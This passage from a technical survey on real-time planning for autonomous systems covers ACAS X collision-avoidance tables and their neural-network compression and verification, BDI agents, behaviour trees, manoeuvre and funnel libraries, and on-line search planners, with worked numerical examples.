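More recent work addresses both computation and storage. *A High-Performant Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programming Solver* (2024) proves that the combinations of binding limits form a connected graph, so its solver can move from one region to the next instead of testing every combination. *Partially-Supervised Neural Network Model For Quadratic Multiparametric Programming* (2025) develops a neural network to solve the same kind of problem. It also describes a harder case, in which some decisions are whole numbers, such as how many pumps to run. The regions can then have curved boundaries, and researchers have used approximations to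 keep them flat.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Airliners carry a system that watches nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The system now in general use, TCAS, follows hand-written rules based on straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that a small change to these rules can affect safety and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore backed a successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table of numbers. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

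The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and states and actions have costs. The other aircraft's manoeuvres are chance events in this model, rather than an opponent's moves as in a safety game. For vertical advisories, the state consists of the two aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation. This time replaces all the horizontal positions and speeds, which vertical advisories cannot change, and keeps the table small enough to compute.

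The model assumes that the intruder's acceleration follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and that pilots respond after a random delay. It assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, to discourage needless alerts.

An algorithm called dynamic programming fills in the table backwards from the moment of possible collision. Suppose altitude comes in whole levels, each advisory costs 1 per step, and being at the intruder's level when time runs out costs 100. With no advisory, the difference in altitude stays the same half the time and shifts up or down by one level a quarter of the time each. An advisory to climb adds one level with probability 3/4 and otherwise has no effect. An advisory to descend works the same way in the other direction. The expected costs are:

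| Steps left | Levels above the intruder | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 13.5 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1.25 | 20.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |

The algorithm computes the one-step rows first and then uses the lowest cost in each to fill in the two-step rows. For example, with two steps left, an aircraft that is one level above the intruder and receives no advisory has an expected cost of ¼ × 26 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 7.

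When the aircraft is two levels above the intruder with two steps left, the best choice is to wait. It has a one-in-four chance of needing an advisory a step later, when there will still be time to give one. When the aircraft starts level with the intruder, no action rules out a collision. The elimination algorithm for safety games would mark that state as lost and give no further guidance, but dynamic programming still finds the least dangerous action.

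In flight, the aircraft is rarely exactly on a grid point, and its sensors leave some doubt about where it is. The tracking software therefore supplies a set of weighted possible states. For each state, ACAS X interpolates between the costs stored at the surrounding grid points. It then averages the results by weight and picks the advisory with the lowest average cost. If the example aircraft is equally likely to be one or two levels above the intruder with two steps left, the average cost is about 3.6 for no advisory and 1.1 for climbing, so the system advises a climb. If it knew that the aircraft was two levels above, it would wait.

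ACAS X then adjusts the scores for factors the table omits. For instance, it discourages descents near the ground and makes two equipped aircraft choose opposite vertical directions. If there are several intruders, it scores each advisory against each intruder separately and chooses the advisory whose worst score is best. This avoids a separate table for every number of intruders, but the combined choice is not itself the result of the optimisation. With one intruder on each side at equal distances, the horizontal logic may advise no turn.

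### Fitting the table into an aircraft

The horizontal table for ACAS Xu is much larger than the vertical one because its state has seven variables. Julian and colleagues report that dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly shrank the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each. The smaller table still took up over 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics could hold about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues tried to compress the table further.

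| Representation | Storage | States where the advisory changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced table | over 2 GB | reference |
| Decision tree | up to 100 MB | more than 6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | about 2% |

Two per cent of 120 million is still about 2.4 million states. The single large network was also 50 times slower than the table. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but with up to 30 intruders the system could need hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories, on slower hardware. Julian and colleagues solved the speed problem by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs for any given state, and the whole set was slightly faster than the table.

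In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.85 per 10,000 with the first set of small networks, about 25% higher than the table's 1.47. One cause was a penalty that made the table's scores jump, which a continuous network reproduces badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back with a formula at run time. They also retrained the networks to respond properly to the run-time adjustments. The final version lowered the probability to 1.45 per 10,000, which is too close to the table's 1.47 to show that it is safer, and it reversed its advisories slightly more often than the table did.

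### Proofs about tables and networks

A program that checks a million states per second can check all 120 million states of the ACAS Xu table in two minutes. The check can also cover the states between grid points, because ACAS Xu gives each of them the scores of the nearest grid point, which the program has already checked. If a table uses linear interpolation instead, each score is a weighted average of the scores at the corners of a grid cell, so an advisory with the best score at every corner also has the best score everywhere inside the cell.

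Such a check shows what the system will advise, but not whether the advice prevents a collision. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues addressed that question with a hybrid model, which combines discrete events, such as a new advisory, with the continuous motion of the aircraft. For each advisory, they worked out the states in which following it is safe. Their theorem, which *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates, is that an aircraft never collides if it starts with a safe advisory and switches to another only when it is inside the new advisory's safe region, however many times it switches.

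The regions depend heavily on how the pilot reacts. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one must gain 100 feet by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the manoeuvre takes about 10.6 seconds. If the pilot responds after eight seconds, it takes about 13.6 seconds. An advisory issued 12 seconds before the aircraft meet is therefore early enough for the five-second response but too late for the eight-second one.

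Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advisories of an ACAS X version then under development and found states where the advisory was outside its safe region. In those states, the stored advisory is not safe by itself, but a collision need not follow, because the system may still have time to issue a stronger advisory.

Their model also limited how the intruder could move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead treats the intruder as a second player that makes its own decisions, which is the kind of game that was used to determine the warehouse cart's safe set.

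A neural network can't be checked entry by entry like a table, because its inputs can take any value in a range. To verify the ACAS Xu networks, *Reluplex* (2017) represents each one as linear equations together with the on-or-off condition of each ReLU. It then searches for an input that violates a required property, such as always giving an alert when an intruder is nearby. If there is none, the property holds for every input in the range. Each network has 300 hidden units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Reluplex avoids trying them all by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. The 45 networks became a standard test for verification tools, and *MUC-G4* (2025) still uses them to study how to verify a network again after compressing it.

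These properties concern one decision at a time. Julian and Kochenderfer later analysed the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's path and the new position leads to new advice. This kind of analysis divides the states into small cells, finds every advisory the network could give in each cell, and determines which cells the aircraft could reach next. If repeating these steps never leads to a collision cell, the system is safe within the model. The method overestimates what the aircraft can reach, so it may flag collisions that cannot happen, but it does not miss any that the model allows.

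### What the encounter model leaves out

Developers estimate how often ACAS X would fail by simulating it against an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another. The encounter models updated before ACAS X was developed were built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS suited the air traffic of the 1990s but began to issue too many unnecessary alerts as the skies became busier. A table can also become outdated as traffic changes, but replacing it only requires loading a new one.

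Pilots also do not always behave as the models assume. The Air Current reports FAA figures showing that 65% of pilots comply with TCAS advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend, and that compliance is much lower near the ground. A proof that assumes compliance within a fixed time does not cover the remaining encounters. ACAS X may raise compliance if fewer nuisance alerts lead pilots to trust it more.

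Flight tests of ACAS Xa revealed problems in the software used with the table. The development team flew 279 scripted encounters and later evaluated the system for nine months in ordinary operations. The nine-month trial led the team to change the software that tracks other aircraft and the logic for traffic alerts, which warn of nearby aircraft without recommending a manoeuvre.

Another limit is that both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress manoeuvre advisories at low altitude. One example is the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over the Potomac River in January 2025. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* describes a hearing at which the FAA's TCAS programme manager said that either system would have given only a traffic alert before the crash, with no advice on how to manoeuvre. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of ACAS Xr in the helicopter gave its crew a traffic alert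 73 seconds before the collision.

### Deployment

ACAS Xa has a published technical standard. A year after the accident, FlightGlobal reported that US and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. In late 2024, the FAA revised its guidance on using collision-avoidance systems (NBAA, 2024). The guidance did not require ACAS X, which AVweb expected to enter use over the next few years (*FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade*). The rules still require TCAS on large aircraft.

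Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 could change this. *H.R. 7239* (2026) would require the FAA to submit a plan to advance the deployment of ACAS X. The ALERT Act would require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could give advisories at lower altitudes, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

Reliable Robotics has completed FAA flight tests around airports with an ACAS X-based system for uncrewed aircraft, AVweb reports in *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*. The system gives alerts and guidance to a remote pilot, and the test data will help shape technical standards for such systems.

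## Plan skeletons filled in at run time

Schoppers kept his universal plans small by using variables in their rules. Plan skeletons also use variables, but for whole courses of action, and the agent fills in the details at run time.

*The Concept and Implementation of Skeletal Plans* (Peter Friedland and Yumi Iwasaki, 1985) describes a program that designed experiments in molecular genetics. It picked a stored outline that suited the goal, then chose a specific laboratory technique for each step. Unlike a biologist, a robot often can't wait for such a program to finish. In 1987, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which chooses among stored procedures while the world around it changes. Stored procedures are attractive because building plans from scratch takes so much computation that it may not suit systems with tight real-time constraints, as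 Vieira, Moreira and colleagues explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2007).

### The belief-desire-intention cycle

PRS is the ancestor of many belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Beliefs are the facts the agent currently holds about its surroundings, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. AgentSpeak, a language Anand Rao introduced in 1996, reduces PRS to its essentials. Each stored plan has a triggering event, a context that must match the agent's beliefs, and a body of actions and sub-goals.

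Here is a small library for a car that is travelling at 50 km/h when something blocks its lane. The capital letters are variables.

| Plan | Triggering event | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | X blocks the lane D metres ahead | D is at least 60; lane L is next to the car's lane and open | signal towards L; achieve "car in L"; drive past X |
| Stop | X blocks the lane D metres ahead | D is at least 25 | brake to a halt before X |
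| Merge | new goal "car in L" | L has a gap beside the car | steer into L |
| Wait | new goal "car in L" | L has no gap beside the car | slow down; achieve "car in L" |

Leaving out messages from other agents, the cycle that Vieira and colleagues define runs as follows:

1. Event. The sensors detect a van 80 metres ahead. The agent adds this to its beliefs, which creates an event. If several events are waiting, a selection function written by the programmer picks one.
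2. Relevant plans. The interpreter compares the event with the triggers. Pass and Stop match, with X bound to the van and D to 80.
3. Context test. The interpreter compares the contexts with the agent's beliefs. Both hold, and the test binds L to the left lane. Both plans are now applicable.
4. Selection. A second function picks one applicable plan. Suppose it takes the first in the library, which is Pass.
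5. Commitment. The agent adds Pass to its intentions, with the variables filled in.
6. Execution. A third function picks an intention, and the agent carries out one step of it by signalling left.

When the agent later reaches the sub-goal "car in left lane", this creates another event. The agent chooses between Merge and Wait only at that point, based on the current traffic, which the designer could not have known. However, the interpreter tests a plan's context only when it selects the plan. If roadworks close the left lane after the agent has selected Pass, the agent keeps following that plan until a step fails, unless the programmer has added further tests to the plan's body.

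The time for one cycle depends mostly on the context test. If the event has already bound all the variables, each condition takes one look-up, so testing ten relevant plans with three conditions each takes 30 look-ups. If every condition introduces a new variable, a simple interpreter may have to try every combination of beliefs. With 50 beliefs, there are 50³ = 125,000 combinations per plan, or 1.25 million for all ten. A designer who needs a tight bound therefore has to limit the number of beliefs and unbound variables.

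Limiting the length of each cycle does not by itself limit the response time. The agent handles one event per cycle, so if a cycle takes up to 5 milliseconds and nine other events come first, the car may take 50 milliseconds to react to the van. Pass can also go on indefinitely, even though every cycle is short, because Wait restarts its own sub-goal.

### Deadlines for goals and tasks

Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time BDI Agents*, point out that common BDI frameworks can run tasks at set times but do not represent time when they make decisions. In their design, every goal has a deadline and a priority, and every action has a start time and an expected duration. The agent first looks in its library for a plan that meets the deadline. If there isn't one, it calls the OPTIC planner and stores the resulting plan for later use.

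A lower layer turns the actions into periodic tasks and schedules them on a processor of limited capacity. It uses earliest deadline first, which always runs the task whose deadline is nearest. If each task must finish before its next run is due, and the tasks share only the processor, this rule meets every deadline as long as their shares of the processor add up to at most 1. A task that needs 20 milliseconds in every 100 has a share of 0.2. The design also uses a constant bandwidth server, which reserves a share for tasks with unpredictable demands so that their overruns do not take time from other tasks.

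Traldi and colleagues tested the agent in a video game in which robots collect resources. In one run, a player added a second robot at time 15, while the first was moving. The agent detected the second robot at time 20, when the move ended, and made a new plan that used both robots.

In another run, the planner gave each of two robots at most one action at a time and produced a valid plan that took 600 time units. The scheduler then found that the agent could not run the plan, because the parallel actions at the fourth step needed more computation than the processor could supply. For instance, one processor can run two tasks that each need 0.4 of its capacity but not two that each need 0.6, even when different robots carry out the actions. Traldi and colleagues want the planner to take the processor's capacity into account during its search.

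The scheduler in this design does not account for the time that the planner and the BDI cycle take, so the deadlines cover the tasks but not the decision about which tasks to run. The implementation also reacts to outside events only after all currently scheduled tasks have finished, so it could not reliably brake a car for a pedestrian.

### What is fixed and what is free

Other skeletons divide the work differently between the designer and the running agent.

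| Kind of skeleton | Fixed in advance | Filled in at run time |
|---|---|---|
| BDI plan library | triggers, contexts and steps | objects, and plans for sub-goals |
| Behaviour tree | the order of tests and actions | which branch runs |
| Playbook | roles and their steps | who takes each role, and where |
| Task-and-motion skeleton | the sequence of actions | grips, positions and paths |
| Manoeuvre automaton | manoeuvres and which can follow which | their order, and the time between them |
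| Funnel library | manoeuvres, controllers and safety regions | which manoeuvre to use, and where to place it |

Behaviour trees are common in computer games. Their leaves are conditions and actions. Most of their inner nodes are sequences, which run their children until one fails, or fallbacks, which run their children until one succeeds. For the blocked lane, a fallback could first try the sequence "left lane open, change lane" and then braking. The usual reactive form restarts from the root many times a second, so it detects if the left lane closes. Each pass visits a node at most once, so the longest running time of a pass is easy to bound. An action that takes longer than one pass reports that it is still in progress and lets the program continue.

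A stored structure like this needs very little hardware. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (ICAPS, *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Planning and Robotics*, 2016) describe Instinct, a planner that combines ideas from behaviour trees with an older design called POSH. It fits a plan of up to 255 elements into the 8 kilobytes of working memory on a small microcontroller, which leaves at most about 32 bytes per element. To save memory, the program searches for an element's children when it needs them instead of storing a list of them. The experiments generally ran at eight cycles per second, but the planner reached 20 while reporting every step over wifi and up to 40 with less reporting.

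*STP* (Browning et al., 2005) gives a team of soccer robots a playbook. Each play has conditions for starting and ending it and a sequence of behaviours for each role. During the match, the program assigns robots to roles and adapts their movements to the state of play. It also favours plays that have worked before, which makes the team more adaptable but harder to predict, because its choice of play depends on the history of the match as well as the current position.

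In task and motion planning, which is common for robot arms, filling in the details of a skeleton can be the hardest part. For example, a skeleton might be to grip a mug, carry it to a shelf and put it down. The program has to choose a grip, a spot on the shelf and a path for the arm, and these choices affect one another. A grip that is easy at the table may leave no room for the hand under the shelf above. With 20 grips, 50 spots and 10 paths for each pair, there are 10,000 combinations to check for collisions. If a program that samples possible values finds no solution before its deadline, one may still exist. Storing the sequence removes the search over the order of the actions, but does not bound the time needed to fill in their details.

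### Manoeuvres that fit together

A vehicle can follow one movement with another only if it finishes the first at a speed and angle from which it can begin the second. Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron addressed this constraint in *Robust Hybrid Control for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* with a structure now known as a manoeuvre automaton. Its states are trim trajectories, along which the vehicle's controls and its velocity relative to its own body stay constant. For a car, these are straight lines and circular arcs. Its transitions are manoeuvres, which take the vehicle from one trim trajectory to another in a finite time. A lane change, for example, starts and ends with driving straight ahead.

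The library can be small because most vehicles behave the same way at any position and compass heading. The designer stores one copy of each manoeuvre, and the program shifts and turns it to fit the vehicle's current position and heading. Even so, Frazzoli and colleagues found that storing the trajectories takes a lot of memory, and suggested compressing them to a few parameters from which the on-board computer can rebuild them.

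The running program chooses the sequence of manoeuvres and how long to stay on each trim trajectory. Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second and has a stored lane change that takes three seconds and covers 60 metres. An obstacle is 150 metres ahead, and the car must complete the lane change at least 20 metres before it. The car can drive straight for at most (150 − 20 − 60) / 20 = 3.5 seconds before starting the lane change. If the obstacle is 70 metres away, the result is negative and there is not enough room for the manoeuvre. The program needs only subtraction and division because the designer has already worked out how the car moves.

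*Maneuver-based motion planning for nonlinear systems with symmetries* (2005), by the same three researchers, develops the method further and applies it to a helicopter. Others have combined stored movements with different kinds of search. Marcello Cirillo's truck planner, described in the ICAPS proceedings, joins stored movements between points on a regular grid, and Cirillo tested it on a full-size autonomous truck. *A Framework for Multi-Vehicle Navigation using Feedback-Based Motion Primitives* (2017) divides the space into rectangular regions, chooses a route with a shortest-path algorithm, and uses a manoeuvre automaton to determine which movements can follow one another. In the demonstration, two quadrocopters flew around an obstacle in the wind from a fan.

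### Storing a safety region with each manoeuvre

Wind, worn tyres and modelling errors push a vehicle off its planned path. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) therefore store a region, called a funnel, around each manoeuvre. The vehicle cannot leave the funnel as long as disturbances stay within a known limit.

For example, suppose a car's controller corrects a sideways error of *e* metres by moving back at *e* metres per second, and wind can push the car sideways at up to 0.5 metres per second. At an error of 0.5 metres, the correction is at least as strong as the wind, so a car that starts within 0.5 metres of its path stays within 0.5 metres. If the car is two metres wide, it can safely drive through any gap wider than three metres.

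For a real vehicle, the error includes speeds and angles as well as position, and the region changes during the manoeuvre. Majumdar and Tedrake describe the region as the set of states *x* for which *V*(*t*, *x*) ≤ *ρ*(*t*), where *V* measures the distance from the planned path and *ρ* sets the size of the funnel at time *t*. They must show that a state on the edge never moves outwards faster than the edge does. They turn this condition into a requirement that certain polynomials are never negative, then search for a way to write each one as a sum of squares. For instance, *x*² − 4*x* + 5 equals (*x* − 2)² + 1², so it cannot be negative. The search can fail even when the vehicle would stay inside the funnel.

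The designer also works out which funnels can follow one another. The vehicle can switch if every state at the end of one funnel lies inside the start of the next. The designer can leave position out of this test because the program can shift the next funnel to wherever the vehicle is.

At run time, the program goes through the permitted funnels in order of preference. It tries to shift each one so that it contains the vehicle's current state and avoids all reported obstacles, and it uses the first funnel for which this works. If none works, it starts a fallback manoeuvre. The program plans again at the scheduled switching point, or earlier if the vehicle leaves the funnel or a new obstacle appears inside it.

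In a simulation of a ground vehicle, each of the 20 funnels took five to ten minutes to compute in advance. Choosing among them took about 20 milliseconds on a desktop computer when the program had to check them all. The vehicle travels about 22 centimetres in that time at its top speed of 11 metres per second. The 20 milliseconds is a measured time, not a proven upper bound, and more obstacles would require more collision checks.

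Majumdar and Tedrake then flew a 77-gram model aeroplane indoors, with a motion-capture system to track it and a separate computer to control it. They first tested one funnel, which had taken about an hour to compute, and the aeroplane stayed inside it on all 30 flights. This is good evidence that the model was accurate, but even if the aeroplane left the funnel on one flight in eleven on average, it would have about a 6% chance of staying inside for all 30.

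For the obstacle flights, Majumdar and Tedrake used 40 manoeuvres and gave the planner the obstacles' positions only after launch. The aeroplane flew through 14 of 15 courses without a collision, including one with a hoop that left 23 centimetres on either side of its wings. A few times, usually after a faulty launch, the planner switched off the propeller and let the aeroplane glide to a halt. They repeated those flights and did not count the aborted attempts. The planner chose only one funnel per flight, so the hardware tests did not cover switching between funnels.

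The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than a strict proof. To keep the computation manageable, Majumdar and Tedrake replaced the equations of motion with third-degree polynomials and checked the condition at 10 or 15 moments during each manoeuvre rather than continuously. A safety case would have to account for the errors from both approximations.

### Where skeletons break

Sometimes an agent's library has no applicable plan. If the van first appears 20 metres ahead, for example, neither Pass nor Stop applies. In the formal version of AgentSpeak, the interpreter then discards the event and carries on with its other intentions, so the car would drive into the van. Practical versions normally use a mechanism for handling failed plans instead. A designer can cover these situations with a plan that has no context and so always applies, such as braking as hard as possible, provided that this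 default is safe whenever the car might use it. Majumdar and Tedrake likewise assume that their fallback works from any state in which the program might need it.

Alternatively, the designer can prove that the library suffices for a certain kind of environment. Majumdar and Tedrake did this for a simulated quadrotor with 20 manoeuvres and a stretch of straight flight. They derived limits on the size of the obstacles and the distances between them, and showed that if a forest meets these limits, the program will always find a collision-free funnel, so the quadrotor can fly indefinitely without hitting anything. They acknowledge that designers may not be able to make such assumptions about real forests.

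When several plans apply, the outcome depends on how the agent chooses. The car would be safe with either Pass or Stop, but if Stop came first in the library, it would wait behind the van every time. Some choices also affect safety. In 100 random simulated environments, Majumdar and Tedrake compared their planner, which used funnels, with one that had the same manoeuvres but chose the path that stayed furthest from obstacles. The vehicle generally travelled further before a collision when the planner used funnels. A wide swerve may keep the planned path far from an obstacle but make the vehicle much more sensitive to disturbances, so a narrow gap straight ahead can be safer.

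Plans that are safe separately can be harmful together. Suppose an ambulance approaches from behind while the car is passing the van, and the agent adopts a second plan to pull over to the right. The agent executes one step of one intention at a time, so it may steer left for the first plan and then right, towards the van, for the second. Two plans of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and three in 756,756. Designers can prevent many of these combinations by allowing only one plan at a time to control the steering, or search for harmful ones with model checking, which explores all the states that a program can reach. Instinct allows only one of its top-level behaviours to be active in each cycle. It also runs certain sequences without checking the sensors between steps. This avoids interruptions, but each sequence must be short enough for the robot to ignore its surroundings until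 it finishes.

A plan can also receive values that nobody analysed. The aeroplane's one collision happened during a manoeuvre that was more aggressive than the one in the 30 test flights. The controller commanded more than the control surfaces could deliver. Majumdar and Tedrake had left those limits out of the analysis to save computing time, so the stored funnel was not valid for that manoeuvre. A run-time check can reject a plan before it starts if its speeds, loads or control commands fall outside the range that the designer analysed. A check that only detects when the vehicle has left its funnel may come too late.

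### Adding plans during operation

A larger library leaves fewer gaps but takes longer to search. *PiP-X* (2022) uses funnels to replan as obstacles move, and a sparser library produces coarser plans. An agent can also add plans when it needs them instead of storing everything at the start, as the real-time BDI agent does with its planner's output. In *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Jonathan Styrud and colleagues use a language model to resolve failures that a conventional planner cannot handle, then permanently add the solution to the robot's behaviour tree.

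An agent that adds new plans to its library responds faster the next time it needs them, because it can look them up. But an engineer's check of the original library doesn't cover the enlarged one. A plan added to a library of 200 can interact with any of them, and may displace one that the agent would previously have selected. The same applies to language-model agents that cache their plans. Unless a run-time check is enough to keep every new plan safe, the designer has to hold each one back until someone has tested it against the rest of the library.

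## Generating a finite-horizon plan on line

An on-line planner uses the environment model to work out a new plan for whatever state the car is in. A car that relies on stored plans has to fall back on a default if it has none for its current situation, such as a van 20 metres ahead.

### The planning cycle

Each cycle runs as follows:

1. Estimate the state. The program combines the latest sensor readings with its earlier estimate. If the readings leave room for doubt, it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in.
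2. Predict. The program uses the model to work out what the available actions could lead to.
3. Search or optimise. It compares courses of action up to the horizon and picks the best one it finds.
4. Execute the first step of that plan.
5. Return to step 1. The program can discard the rest of the plan or use it as a starting point for the next search.

*Tru-POMDP* (2025) gives one cycle per second as an example rate for a robot planning its tasks. The four-rotor drone in *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking* (2026) plans every 20 milliseconds.

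A guaranteed time limit has to cover the whole cycle, because the search is only part of it. In *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026), the optimiser for a motorised mount never took more than 2.8 milliseconds. But with measurement, prediction and communication included, 100 of 12,588 cycles exceeded the 10-millisecond limit, and the longest took 44 milliseconds.

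### Searching a tree of actions and reactions

Suppose an agent can choose among five actions at each step, and the environment can react to each in four ways. One step gives 20 branches and *H* steps give 20ᴴ. At one microsecond per branch, the search takes:

| Horizon | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 milliseconds |
| 2 | 400 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 milliseconds |
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.16 seconds |
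| 5 | 3,200,000 | 3.2 seconds |

The agent can look three steps ahead within a limit of 100 milliseconds. It could look four steps ahead on a computer ten times faster, and six on one a thousand times faster.

The program scores the state at the end of each branch and works backwards, taking the best score where the agent moves and either the worst score or the probability-weighted average where the environment moves. Suppose slowing down leaves a gap of 10 metres to the next car whatever happens, while keeping speed leaves 20 metres after three of the four possible reactions and none after the fourth. If all four are equally likely, keeping speed has the better average, 15 metres against 10, but its worst case is a collision. Only the worst-case score gives a guarantee against every reaction in the model, and that guarantee extends no further than the horizon.

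Alpha-beta pruning often lets worst-case search skip branches without changing its answer. If the program has already given slowing down a score of 10 metres and then finds that keeping speed can lead to the collision, it can ignore the other three reactions to keeping speed. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs only 5ᴴ + 4ᴴ − 1 branches, or 94,508 for seven steps, which fits into 100 milliseconds. If it examines them in a bad order, it may skip nothing, so the designer can still promise only three steps.

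Heuristics can put promising moves first without reducing accuracy. They can also discard branches that look unpromising. If the program ignores some of the agent's actions, it may miss a good plan, but any plan it finds is as safe as it would be in a full search. But ignoring some of the environment's reactions can make a dangerous plan look safe.

Abstraction shrinks the search tree by making each step represent a longer action. The driving planner in *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) chooses among nine manoeuvres that each last two seconds. Over eight seconds, this gives 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences, whereas choosing among nine options every tenth of a second would give about 10⁷⁶. The drawback is that no plan can change course partway through a manoeuvre, although the car can replan before the manoeuvre ends.

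Jin and colleagues use a prediction program to draw 64 scenarios for the other road users. Each scenario fixes how they will move for the whole eight seconds, so the planner can search the 64 trees separately. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after the car's first manoeuvre. The planner therefore assigns little value to edging forward to look past a parked van, because it treats what is there as known after that manoeuvre, whether or not the car looks.

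The sample can also miss rare behaviour. If the 64 scenarios are independent, there is about a 53% chance that none of them includes a behaviour with a 1% probability. When Jin and colleagues refine the chosen route, they partly compensate by sampling hazardous behaviour more often and weighting the averages to correct for this.

In the hardest simulated scenes, with recorded traffic, their planner scored 82.8 out of 100 with 14 milliseconds of planning. Two earlier planners that used the same number of scenarios scored 81.8 and 81.2, and took 259 and 503 milliseconds. Including prediction, the new planner takes 65 milliseconds in total. Its score stopped improving after about 14 milliseconds of planning, even when it was allowed 100, so the remaining errors probably come from the predictions, the choice of manoeuvres or the scoring rather than from too little search.

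### Sampling and the number of states

Sampling helps most when the environment has more possible reactions than a program could list, as with gusts of wind. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) analyses a planner that has only a simulator. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns a reward and a random next state.

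The planner samples each of *k* actions *C* times from the current state, then does the same from every resulting state, down to depth *H*. It then works backwards, averaging the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state. The amount of computation is proportional to (*kC*)ᴴ.

Kearns and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance *ε*, *C* and *H* can be chosen so that the agent's expected total reward from every state is within *ε* of the best possible. These values do not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. To compare actions, the planner needs only the average value of the possible next states, which a small sample estimates well even though it represents the states themselves poorly.

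With five actions and three sampled reactions to each, a tree H steps deep has 15ᴴ branches. If the environment has only four possible reactions, sampling saves little, cutting a four-step search from 160 milliseconds to 51. If it has a million, a full search takes five seconds to look one step ahead, while the sampled tree stays the same size.

The computation still grows exponentially with the horizon H, and Kearns and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable for a planner that has only a simulator. Their proof uses a tree with two actions at each state and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing the simulator returns earlier in the tree indicates which leaf has the reward, so the planner needs on the order of 2ᴴ calls to find it.

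The values of *C* and *H* in the theorem are also far too large to use. Suppose there are five actions, each step gives a reward of at most 1, and each reward counts 10% less than the one before. To keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible total, the formulas give a horizon of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action, or more than 10⁹⁰⁰ branches. Practical planners choose values that fit the available time and lose the theorem's guarantee. Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation, such as taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, merging repeated states, and estimating the value of the last states instead of searching further.

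Even the full guarantee covers only average performance, so if a collision has a finite penalty, a near-optimal planner may choose actions that carry a small chance of one. Random sampling also makes the agent less predictable, as it does in randomised universal plans.

Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, measured how much the time limit affects performance. A simulated robot had to cross a small map with unknown obstacles, a problem with about 10³⁹ states. The table gives the average reward over 200 runs. Reaching the goal earns 20, discounted for the time taken, and collisions and delays reduce the reward.

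| Planner | 0.01 seconds per step | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 8.8 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 3.1 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| DESPOT | 0.3 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| POMCP | −2.1 | −1.9 | −0.5 |

VOPP, the paper's own planner, runs 50,000 simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. DESPOT and POMCP use only the main processor, so the table compares hardware as well as methods.

### Escaping a robot predator

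*Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) compares two planners with live mice. The prey had to cross an arena about 2.3 metres wide, with obstacles to hide behind, while a robot hunted it. The robot headed for the prey when the prey was in view, and otherwise for a random place that the robot could not see. If the robot came within 27.5 centimetres of the prey, it fired a puff of air and the run counted as a capture.

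Two trained mice made 230 runs and escaped in 86% of them. They averaged 0.76 metres per second, and the arena's cells were 11 centimetres apart, so a computer-controlled prey moving at the same speed had about 150 milliseconds per move. Espinosa and colleagues allowed an average of 75% of that time for planning, enough for 1,000 branches.

One planner was POMCP, a widely used method from 2010 that spends more samples on branches that have gone well, while still trying those it has tried less. POMCP works poorly when the reward is many steps away, because most samples never reach it. The other, TLPPO, first uses the map to find places where the space changes sharply from closed to open, such as the edge of an obstacle. It branches only at these places, and only towards other such places visible from there.

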